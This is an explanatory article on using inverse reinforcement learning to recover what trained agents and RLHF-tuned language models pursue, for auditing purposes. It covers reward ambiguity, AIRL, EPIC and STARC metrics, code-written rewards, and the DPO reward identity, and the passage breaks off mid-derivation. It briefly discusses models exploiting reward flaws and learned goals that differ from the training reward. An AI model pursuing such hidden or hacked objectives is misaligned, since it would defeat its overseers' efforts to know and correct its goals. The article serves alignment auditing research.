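# Inverse Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trained AI Agents to Recover Their Objectives

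## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what could it recover from a trained AI?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers assume that the agent acts more or less sensibly and look for a reward function that would explain what it does. A reward function gives a number to each situation, action or outcome, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later. IRL is closely related to revealed preference, an approach economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. For most of IRL's history, researchers used it to study taxi drivers, helicopter pilots and animals. They now also apply it to trained AI systems, including language models, to find out what training has led those systems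 to pursue.

### The problem and its inverse

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies a reward, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For example, an agent might start in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a door in cell 5. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies. In each state it has three *actions*: step left, step right or stay. A step into a wall leaves it where it was. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. This corridor is deterministic, so a step right from cell 2 always ends in cell 3. The reward is 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for anything else. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

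Comparing policies takes a single score. The *return* adds up the rewards along a path and counts later ones for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the door collects its reward on the fourth step, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If it stands still for one step first, the return drops to 0.656. The optimal policy is to step right in every cell. The value of an action, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 4, stepping right has a value of 1, staying 0.9 and stepping left 0.81. The states, actions, transitions, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process.

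IRL starts with the same elements as reinforcement learning, except that the reward is unknown. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They considered three cases. In the first, the observer knows the entire policy and can list every state in a table. In the second, there are too many states to list, and the reward must be a weighted sum of given features. In the third and most realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

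In the corridor example, the observer sees the agent step right four times and has to infer that its goal is the door. A reward of 1 for entering cell 5 fits this behavior, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal. Many reward functions can fit the same behavior, a problem that Ng and Russell called a key issue and that is now known as reward ambiguity.

### What the observer has to assume

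An observer can't predict an agent's behaviour from its reward function alone. A chess player who loses her queen may want to lose, or may want to win but play badly, and the moves are the same in both cases. The observer therefore needs an assumption about how the agent turns reward into action, called a behavioural model. The agent's planner is the rule it actually follows, including its errors and biases. If the behavioural model differs from the planner, the model is misspecified. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes.

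The simplest is perfect optimality. The agent only ever takes actions with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\text{ only if }\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

This is brittle. One step to the left in the corridor, and the hypothesis that the agent is after the door is dead.

Boltzmann rationality softens it. Every action has some chance, and better actions have more:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

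The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When $\beta$ is near 0 it picks almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always picking the best action. The agent makes more mistakes where they reduce its reward less. With $\beta = 20$, the corridor agent steps right 86% of the time in cell 4 but only 68% of the time in cell 1, where the door is further away and a wasted step makes less difference to its reward.

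The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the agent maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that does best on this score has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in the place of $\beta$, but it uses a different value function:

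$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

A Boltzmann agent rates each action as if it were going to act perfectly from then on, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. If she knows she might miss a connection, she has reason to take the direct train.

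Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the practical reason for the entropy bonus in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The bonus lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, so no recorded behaviour is impossible under the model. This is convenient for the observer, but it isn't evidence that the agent's mistakes are random. Behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's objective and how well the agent pursues it.

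### Three families of method

Any behavioural model leaves many rewards standing, and the main families of IRL differ in how they choose among them.

- **Maximum margin** methods pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell's algorithms work this way.
- **Maximum entropy** methods find the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrations on chosen features, and read the reward off the weights that produce the match. In the version of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with no chance in the environment, the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its total reward.
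- **Bayesian** methods return a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior and update it on each observed action, with the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood.

Maximum entropy IRL has scaled better than Bayesian IRL. Gleave and Toyer report that methods based on maximum entropy IRL can handle simulated robots with continuous controls, while as of 2022 researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple environments.

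### From people and animals to AI systems

Ng and Russell, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gave two reasons for inferring rewards: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave successfully in some domain. Much of the engineering pursued the second goal. In the best-known case, described in Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

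Imitating an expert does not require recovering the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their learner would perform close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovered that reward. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward is fine for imitation if it yields good flying, but an observer who wants to understand an agent's motives needs to infer its true preferences. Auditing an AI system also requires the true preferences, so the successes in robotics are weaker evidence that the method would work for auditing than they appear.

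IRL can be useful even though developers choose an AI system's reward, because the trained system may pursue something different. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune language models, is an example. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this tuning. The reward model's score is the training reward, and anyone with access to the reward model can compute it for any answer. But that score doesn't show what the tuned language model has come to pursue, because training adjusted its weights until its answers scored well, and no one wrote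 a goal into it.

The formal framework also applies fairly easily to text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Every part of this process is known except the reward. The transition, for example, is deterministic, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" always gives "The color of the sky is".

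Few people have used IRL this way. *IR$^3$* (2026), which attempts it, notes that IRL has had little use for auditing RLHF-tuned models after training, and that recent work with language models has mostly used it to guide training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, give the usual motive, which is that the reward functions behind these models are opaque and a model can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the reward instead of doing what people wanted. They propose treating the tuned model's outputs as "expert" demonstrations and using them to recover the reward that guided its training. Their proposal gives little attention to the fact that training can produce a goal that differs from that reward.

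### Three meanings of "objective"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three things that people call a system's objective. The base objective is the criterion that training used to select the system, which for a reinforcement learning agent is the training reward. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears to optimise, which the paper defines as what perfect IRL would recover. If the system contains a process that searches for outcomes that score well on some objective, that objective is the mesa-objective. The broader term "internal goal" covers whatever inside the system, if anything, represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it.

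Their example is an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behaviour in the training mazes would look the same either way. The five-cell corridor can separate all three meanings. Suppose its door is red and always in cell 5, and the developers reward the agent for reaching the door. Training produces a network that takes in a picture of the corridor, locates the nearest red thing, moves towards it and stays there. An observer who records states as cell numbers runs IRL on the agent's walks and recovers a reward of 1 for entering cell 5.

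The agent is now in cell 3 of a new corridor, with a blue door in cell 1, a red bucket in cell 4 and nothing in cell 5.

| Meaning of "objective" | In the corridor | Where it is | Behaviour it predicts in the new corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Reach the door | In the developers' code | Walk left to cell 1 |
| Recovered reward | Enter cell 5 | In the observer's output | Walk right, past the bucket, to cell 5 |
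| Internal goal | Reach red things | Somewhere in the network's weights | Step right to the bucket and stay |

The agent goes to the bucket. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, the system's output depends only on what is inside it, and no longer on the training reward. The observer's answer explained the original walks well, but it fails here too. According to Ramachandran and Amir, Russell's statement of the problem requires measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", and the observer had measurements from only one.

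Observing the agent in more circumstances would help rule out some rewards. After one run with the bucket, "enter cell 5" no longer fits the behaviour, while "reach red things" does. But a reward of 1 for whatever action the network takes and 0 for every other action also fits, and would fit in any corridor. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, whose behaviour perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A reward that rationalises the behaviour therefore always exists, but it may not match anything in the system.

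The network may also have no internal goal for the recovered reward to match. Training could just as well have produced a network that steps right whatever the picture shows and represents no outcome. That network would still walk to cell 5 in the new corridor, as the recovered reward predicts.

### Answers that someone can mark

A capability can usually be checked. A marker can often verify a solution to a maths problem that they could never have found, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Sun and van der Schaar note that maths and coding tasks have rule-based reward signals for this reason, while most other tasks have none. A gradeable target is a quantity against which an answer can be scored right or wrong. The integral of a function is one, but there is no obvious gradeable target for what an AI system wants, and this affects how much we can conclude from any IRL result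 on such a system.

The IRL literature met the difficulty early, in deciding how to measure its own errors. Arora and Doshi go through the options. Comparing the recovered reward with the true one number by number misleads, because doubling every reward changes the numbers and leaves the optimal policy alone. Counting the states in which the two policies differ misleads as well, since a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the inverse learning error:

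$$\text{ILE} = \left\lVert V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat{\pi}_E} \right\rVert_p$$

Here $V^{\pi_E}$ lists the expected return from each state under the expert's policy, and $V^{\hat{\pi}_E}$ lists the same for the policy that is optimal under the recovered reward. The bars with subscript $p$ denote the distance between the two lists. Both sets of returns use the true reward, so the measure can be computed only when that reward is already known. This is the case in tests of the method but not in its intended use.

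One way around this is to test IRL on agents trained with a known reward. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with known rewards, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and measured how far their estimates were from those rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues fit a reward model, tune a language model on it, and compare the reward IRL recovers with that reward model. These comparisons test whether IRL recovers the training reward. In the corridor example, "reach the door" would count as fully correct, even though it is the wrong answer about the agent that walks to the bucket. Researchers can also deliberately train a system to have a particular goal, called a planted goal, and compare IRL's result with the goal they intended, though the training may not have produced exactly that goal.

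The other candidate is held-out behaviour, which is behaviour of the same system that the observer didn't use for fitting. Ziebart and colleagues used it with the driving records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, fitting road preferences to a fifth of the usable trips and predicting the routes of the rest from each trip's start and destination. On average, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. Anyone can check that score without knowing what a taxi driver wants. But it measures how well routes are predicted, and several accounts of what an agent wants can score the same. For example, "reach the door", "reach red things" and "enter cell 5" would all score 100% on any number of further walks down the original corridor.

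## How well does it recover the reward of reinforcement-learning agents?

Many standard tests of IRL use agents trained on a known reward, as Ramachandran and Amir's did. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) produced its "expert" demonstrations this way and hid the reward from the IRL algorithm. The paper's aim was to avoid writing rewards by hand, but its set-up also allows the recovered reward to be compared with the training reward. This is close to a best case for IRL on AI systems, because the agents are good at their tasks and the rewards are simple and known.

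### Grading a recovered reward

The oldest test is to train a new agent on the recovered reward and measure how much of the true reward it collects. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a correct reward can fail this test if the learning algorithm can't optimise it, and that a wrong reward can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose an agent can go to one of three places. The true reward is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but the recovered reward is 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the recovered reward passes. If the way to A is then blocked, the agent trained on the recovered reward goes to C, even though B has a higher true reward.

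A test that takes less computation checks whether the two rewards rank episodes similarly. Researchers score the same recorded episodes with both rewards and correlate the totals. This becomes unreliable when episodes start in different states. Shaping, which adds bonuses to a reward without changing the best behaviour, can then move the correlation anywhere from perfectly positive to perfectly negative.

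Distance measures compare the reward functions directly, after removing differences that can't affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s) + \gamma\left(\bar R(s') - \bar R\right)$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and $\bar R$ alone is the average when the starting state is random too. The added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

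$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the example with three places, if every transition has equal weight, the correlation and the distance between the true and recovered rewards are both 0.5, even though the recovered reward passed the retraining test perfectly.

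EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition function. This helps if the environment may later change, but it means scoring learned rewards outside the situations they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects. The STARC measures of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, do use the transition function. They have the form

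$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

where $c$ puts a reward into a standard form, $n$ measures its size and $m$ measures the distance between the results. One choice of $c$ takes any fixed policy $\pi$, with expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $v(s,a)$ is the expected value of $V^\pi$ in the next state. This removes differences in shaping, in scale, and in how a reward is split among an action's possible outcomes. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two cells, rewards of 2 and 0 for those cells count the same as rewards of 1 and 1.

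A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in that environment the same way. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, where regret is the true return lost by switching to a policy that the recovered reward rates at least as highly. EPIC's guarantee is weaker because it depends on the size of the reward values, which shaping can inflate without changing the differences in return between policies.

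Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and a comparable STARC measure had one of 0.86. Estimates were much less accurate in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. The estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when the correct distance was 0. A reversed reward scored 1.71, so the order was right, but the size of a single score would have been misleading.

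All of these tests need a known reward. When the reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards recovered by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. However, methods that share a wrong model of the agent's behaviour could recover the same wrong reward.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains two networks against each other. One is an imitator, a policy that learns to behave like the demonstrating agent. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a transition came from the agent and not from the imitator. Training repeats four steps:

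1. Run the imitator and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the agent's transitions from the imitator's.
3. Compute a reward from the discriminator, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is high for transitions that look like the agent's.
4. Train the imitator on that reward, then return to the first step.

The discriminator has a special form, so that a reward can be extracted from it:

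$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the imitator's probability of taking the action, and $f$ is the part the discriminator learns. Once the imitator matches the agent perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than $D = 1/2$. Then $\exp f$ equals the agent's probability of taking the action, so $f$ is the logarithm of that probability.

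This is a problem if $f$ is the recovered reward. For example, the noisy corridor agent steps right 86% of the time in cell 4, where $f$ would be about −0.15 for stepping right, −2.1 for staying and −3.9 for stepping left. $f$ would therefore reward copying the agent. If someone moved the door to cell 1, a new agent trained on $f$ would still walk right.

Fu and colleagues' solution is to split $f$ in two:

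$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The recovered reward is $g$, which can depend only on the current state, while $h$ accounts for reward shaping. $g$ provably matches the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected and the true reward depends only on the state. An auditor studying an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know whether the last condition holds.

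The main experiments tested whether the recovered reward still worked after the environment changed. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a new agent trained on it behaved optimally under new transition rules. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random in the same test.

Fu and colleagues then trained an agent to reach a target in a maze and moved the wall afterward. Of the IRL methods they tried, only state-only AIRL produced a reward that consistently led new agents to the target. In another test, after a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, the researchers disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new agent trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl with the other two and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the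 original ant scored −59.

Gleave and colleagues retested AIRL in the maze three years later, with less encouraging results. Their table also includes two methods that had more direct information about the true reward than IRL gets. One fitted a network to reward labels, and the other fitted a network to preferences between trajectories. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return of AIRL's imitator | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
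|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | n/a | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | n/a | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.06 | n/a | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | n/a | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The imitators AIRL trained did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the rewards AIRL recovered failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable for the transitions the imitator made but wrong for those an untrained agent makes. A successful imitator is therefore poor evidence that IRL has recovered the reward.

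They designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to defeat the tests. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real target does. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.0001 when they measured it only on an expert's trajectories, but rose to 0.40 when they added random movements that sometimes reached the spot. Like retraining, a distance measure can completely miss an error if nobody tests the situations where the error matters.

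### Atari games and the inspection of learned rewards

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) made an early attempt to apply AIRL to video games in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. They trained agents on the true game scores and gave the algorithm eight trajectories from each. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the imitator performed about as well as the original agent. But in Enduro, an Atari racing game, a lightly adapted AIRL scored zero, the same as random play. Training the discriminator on more of the imitator's past behaviour produced an imitator that accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars. It scored some points, while the original agent scored over 400.

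Tucker and colleagues evaluated the imitator rather than a new agent trained on the learned reward. Given the maze result, even the Catcher result is clearer evidence of successful imitation than of a recovered reward. The following year, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) described IRL on Atari as unsuccessful even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning.

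One reason to keep trying is that an agent's reward may be much simpler than its policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) illustrate this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A visitor being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict the driver's turns but can predict where the car will end up. They looked inside learned reward networks to see what they computed. They trained these networks directly on the true reward for each transition instead of using IRL, so the learned rewards should be more accurate than rewards inferred from behaviour.

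Even so, the networks learned some odd rules. In one grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The researchers measured which pixels affected the learned reward, guessed the rule and tested it on images they made by hand. The network gave a reward of about 1 when no goal block was visible and about 0 when one was. This worked in training because an agent standing on the block hides it. When the grid had two blocks and the agent covered one, the other was still visible, and the network gave about 0 although the true reward was 1.

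Inspection had found a real error in the learned reward, but a new agent trained on it still did almost as well in the two-block grid as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the error would change the agent's behaviour. If touching some object removed every goal block, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of zero.

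Another shortcut appeared in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. The network responded mostly to the on-screen score, which changes at the moment the agent earns a reward. In Breakout the score updates one step late, and the network responded to the ball instead. These methods show what a learned reward responds to, but not whether an error in it would change an agent's behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) continued this work by using alternative trajectories to explain learned rewards.

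### Rewards written as code

A more recent approach recovers a reward that people can read. GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code), developed at Apple by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. The model gets trajectories from an expert and from a random policy, and writes several functions meant to score the expert's states higher. It then revises the better functions, using examples of states they scored wrongly. The search keeps the functions that best separate the expert's states from the rest, as measured by AIRL's discriminator loss. GRACE can also train an agent on the best function and add that agent's trajectories to the negative examples.

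GRACE's three test settings include BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Across 20 levels, eight expert trajectories per level were enough for GRACE to find rewards that scored every expert state in the test data above every negative one. An agent trained on a single GRACE reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL, an imitation method, reached 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task.

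In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, agents trained on rewards written by GPT-4o reached between 77% and 97% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. In AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, GRACE learned from people using the Clock app and again separated the examples perfectly. But the negative examples came from other apps, so recognising the Clock app would have separated many of them. The BabyAI expert was a scripted bot and the AndroidWorld experts were people, so neither result involved recovering a trained agent's reward.

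The BabyAI results also show that retraining can mislead. On the OpenDoorLoc level, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded every time, while agents trained on the true reward succeeded only 39% of the time. GRACE's rewards can give credit for partial progress, while the true reward comes only at the end, so a higher score can mean that a reward is easier to learn from rather than more accurate. On SortColors, where the agent must move two balls to the correct rooms, GRACE sometimes wrote a reward that ignored where the agent dropped them. Retraining couldn't reveal this error, because agents trained on the true reward also scored zero.

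Reading the code can reveal things that these scores don't. For example, the phone timer reward gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 for the full time, even if the timer isn't running.

Even readable reward code can be misread if its comments are wrong, as they are in GRACE's published reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The comments describe a bonus for negative values of two state features, but the code subtracts 2.5 per unit for negative values and 2 per unit for positive ones, so it favours values near zero. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still achieved at least 95% of the return obtained with the true reward.

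Other recent work interprets trained agents without recovering a reward. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain a single action by finding the surrounding states in which the agent would act the same way, and the smallest changes that would make it act differently. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are readable decision trees. One agent's tree showed that it hadn't learned to seek the goal in general, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava around it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, using over 100 training pipelines.

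### Environment, features and demonstrator

AIRL recovered the reward exactly in environments with 16 states. But a single state in MuJoCo's Humanoid consists of 376 numbers, and a processed Atari screen consists of 28,224. Atari rewards are also abrupt, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. GRACE has trouble with large states too, but because its language model has to reason over long lists of numbers written as text. Sapora and colleagues suggest that this is why GRACE struggled with Humanoid, where AIRL did better using 200 trajectories. They used GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, so newer language models may do better.

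The features supplied to the algorithm can matter as much as the size of the environment. GRACE's BabyAI rewards take a grid that already lists each object's type and colour, and its phone rewards take a text description of the screen. A goal such as "navigate to the cat" would be much harder to write as code that works from raw pixels. Tucker and colleagues tried compressing Atari images, but standard methods often erased small moving objects such as the ball, and an algorithm can't recover a reward for hitting a ball that is missing from its input.

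A better demonstrator doesn't always make the reward easier to recover. AIRL assumes near-optimal demonstrations, so poor ones violate its model of behaviour. But a very good agent takes direct routes, which leave little evidence about what it would do elsewhere. Failures can supply some of that evidence. In a BabyAI task that required opening two doors in a set order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example, such as a run that opens the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes this. But choosing that example requires knowing that the order matters, and an auditor trying to discover the goal may not know that.

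## How can a reward function be computed from a language model?

For a language model tuned with RLHF, an observer can calculate a reward instead of searching for one. If training reached its optimum, the reward for an answer follows from the answer's probabilities under the tuned model and the reference model. Anyone who can run both models can compute these probabilities.

### From reward to probabilities and back

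For a prompt $x$ and a whole answer $y$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, $\beta$ determines how much reward is needed to justify a given divergence from the reference model. It corresponds to $\alpha$ in the maximum-causal-entropy formula, not to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula.

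Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few steps:

1. Write the divergence as an average, so that the whole objective is the average of $R - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
2. Divide by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - R/\beta$.
3. Move $R/\beta$ inside the logarithm, which gives $\log\left(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(R/\beta))\right)$.
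4. Divide $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(R/\beta)$ by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, to turn it into a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$. This leaves over a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that the choice of policy can't affect.
5. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

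The optimum is therefore the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer, which takes far too much computation. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares two of them. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

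| Answer | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning | $\beta$ × log ratio | Reward, with B's set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.139 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.092 | 0 |

The reward for A is higher by $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.139. As a check, a reward of 0.139 multiplies A's weight by $e^{1.39} = 4$. The weights then change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.5, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

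In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) include $\beta$ in their formula for the tuned model but drop it when they solve for the reward. In this example, that would give a gap of 1.39. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the scale is wrong by a factor of ten. An outside observer may not know $\beta$, and some training code changes it during training to keep the divergence near a target.

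The reward also measures how tuning changed the probabilities, so the tuned model's most likely answer may not have the highest reward. If tuning had lowered A's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and raised B's from 0.1 to 0.2, the model would still write A four times as often as B, but B's reward would be higher by 0.081. Using a different reference model can therefore change which answer has the higher reward.

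### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to simplify training. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human judgements, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Replacing each reward with its log ratio cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves an expression that contains only the two language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the tuned model until this expression predicts the human comparisons as well as possible. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the example, the predicted share of people who prefer A is $\sigma(0.139)$, or 53%. The tuned model still writes A 80% of the time because, with a small $\beta$, a slight preference produces a large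 change in behaviour.

For a model tuned with DPO, the log ratio is the reward that training fitted to the human comparisons. If the model was tuned with a separate reward model instead, the log ratio only estimates the training reward, and its accuracy depends on how close training came to the optimum.

### What the identity leaves open

Adding the same number to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, so that number can't be recovered from the model's answers. It can also differ from prompt to prompt. The identity can therefore be used to compare answers to the same prompt, but not to compare the situations that different prompts describe. Suppose one prompt says that the model's developers are monitoring it, and another says that nobody is. The log ratios show which answers tuning favoured in each case, but not whether the reward is higher when the model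 is monitored. Observing a model whose actions affect the situations it meets next may reveal more about its reward, though rewards are ambiguous in other ways in that setting.

The derivation also assumes that training can give each answer any probability and that it reaches the optimum. A real network has limited flexibility, and developers may stop training before reaching the optimum. If they had stopped in the example at probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the formula would give a gap of 0.062, less than half the true gap. Answers the model never wrote during training never received a reward, so their log ratios reflect how the network generalised from other answers.

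A deeper problem is that the formula gives a reward for any two models that assign every answer a probability above zero. Call them $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, and define the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. Reweighting $\pi_0$ by the exponential of this reward over $\beta$ gives

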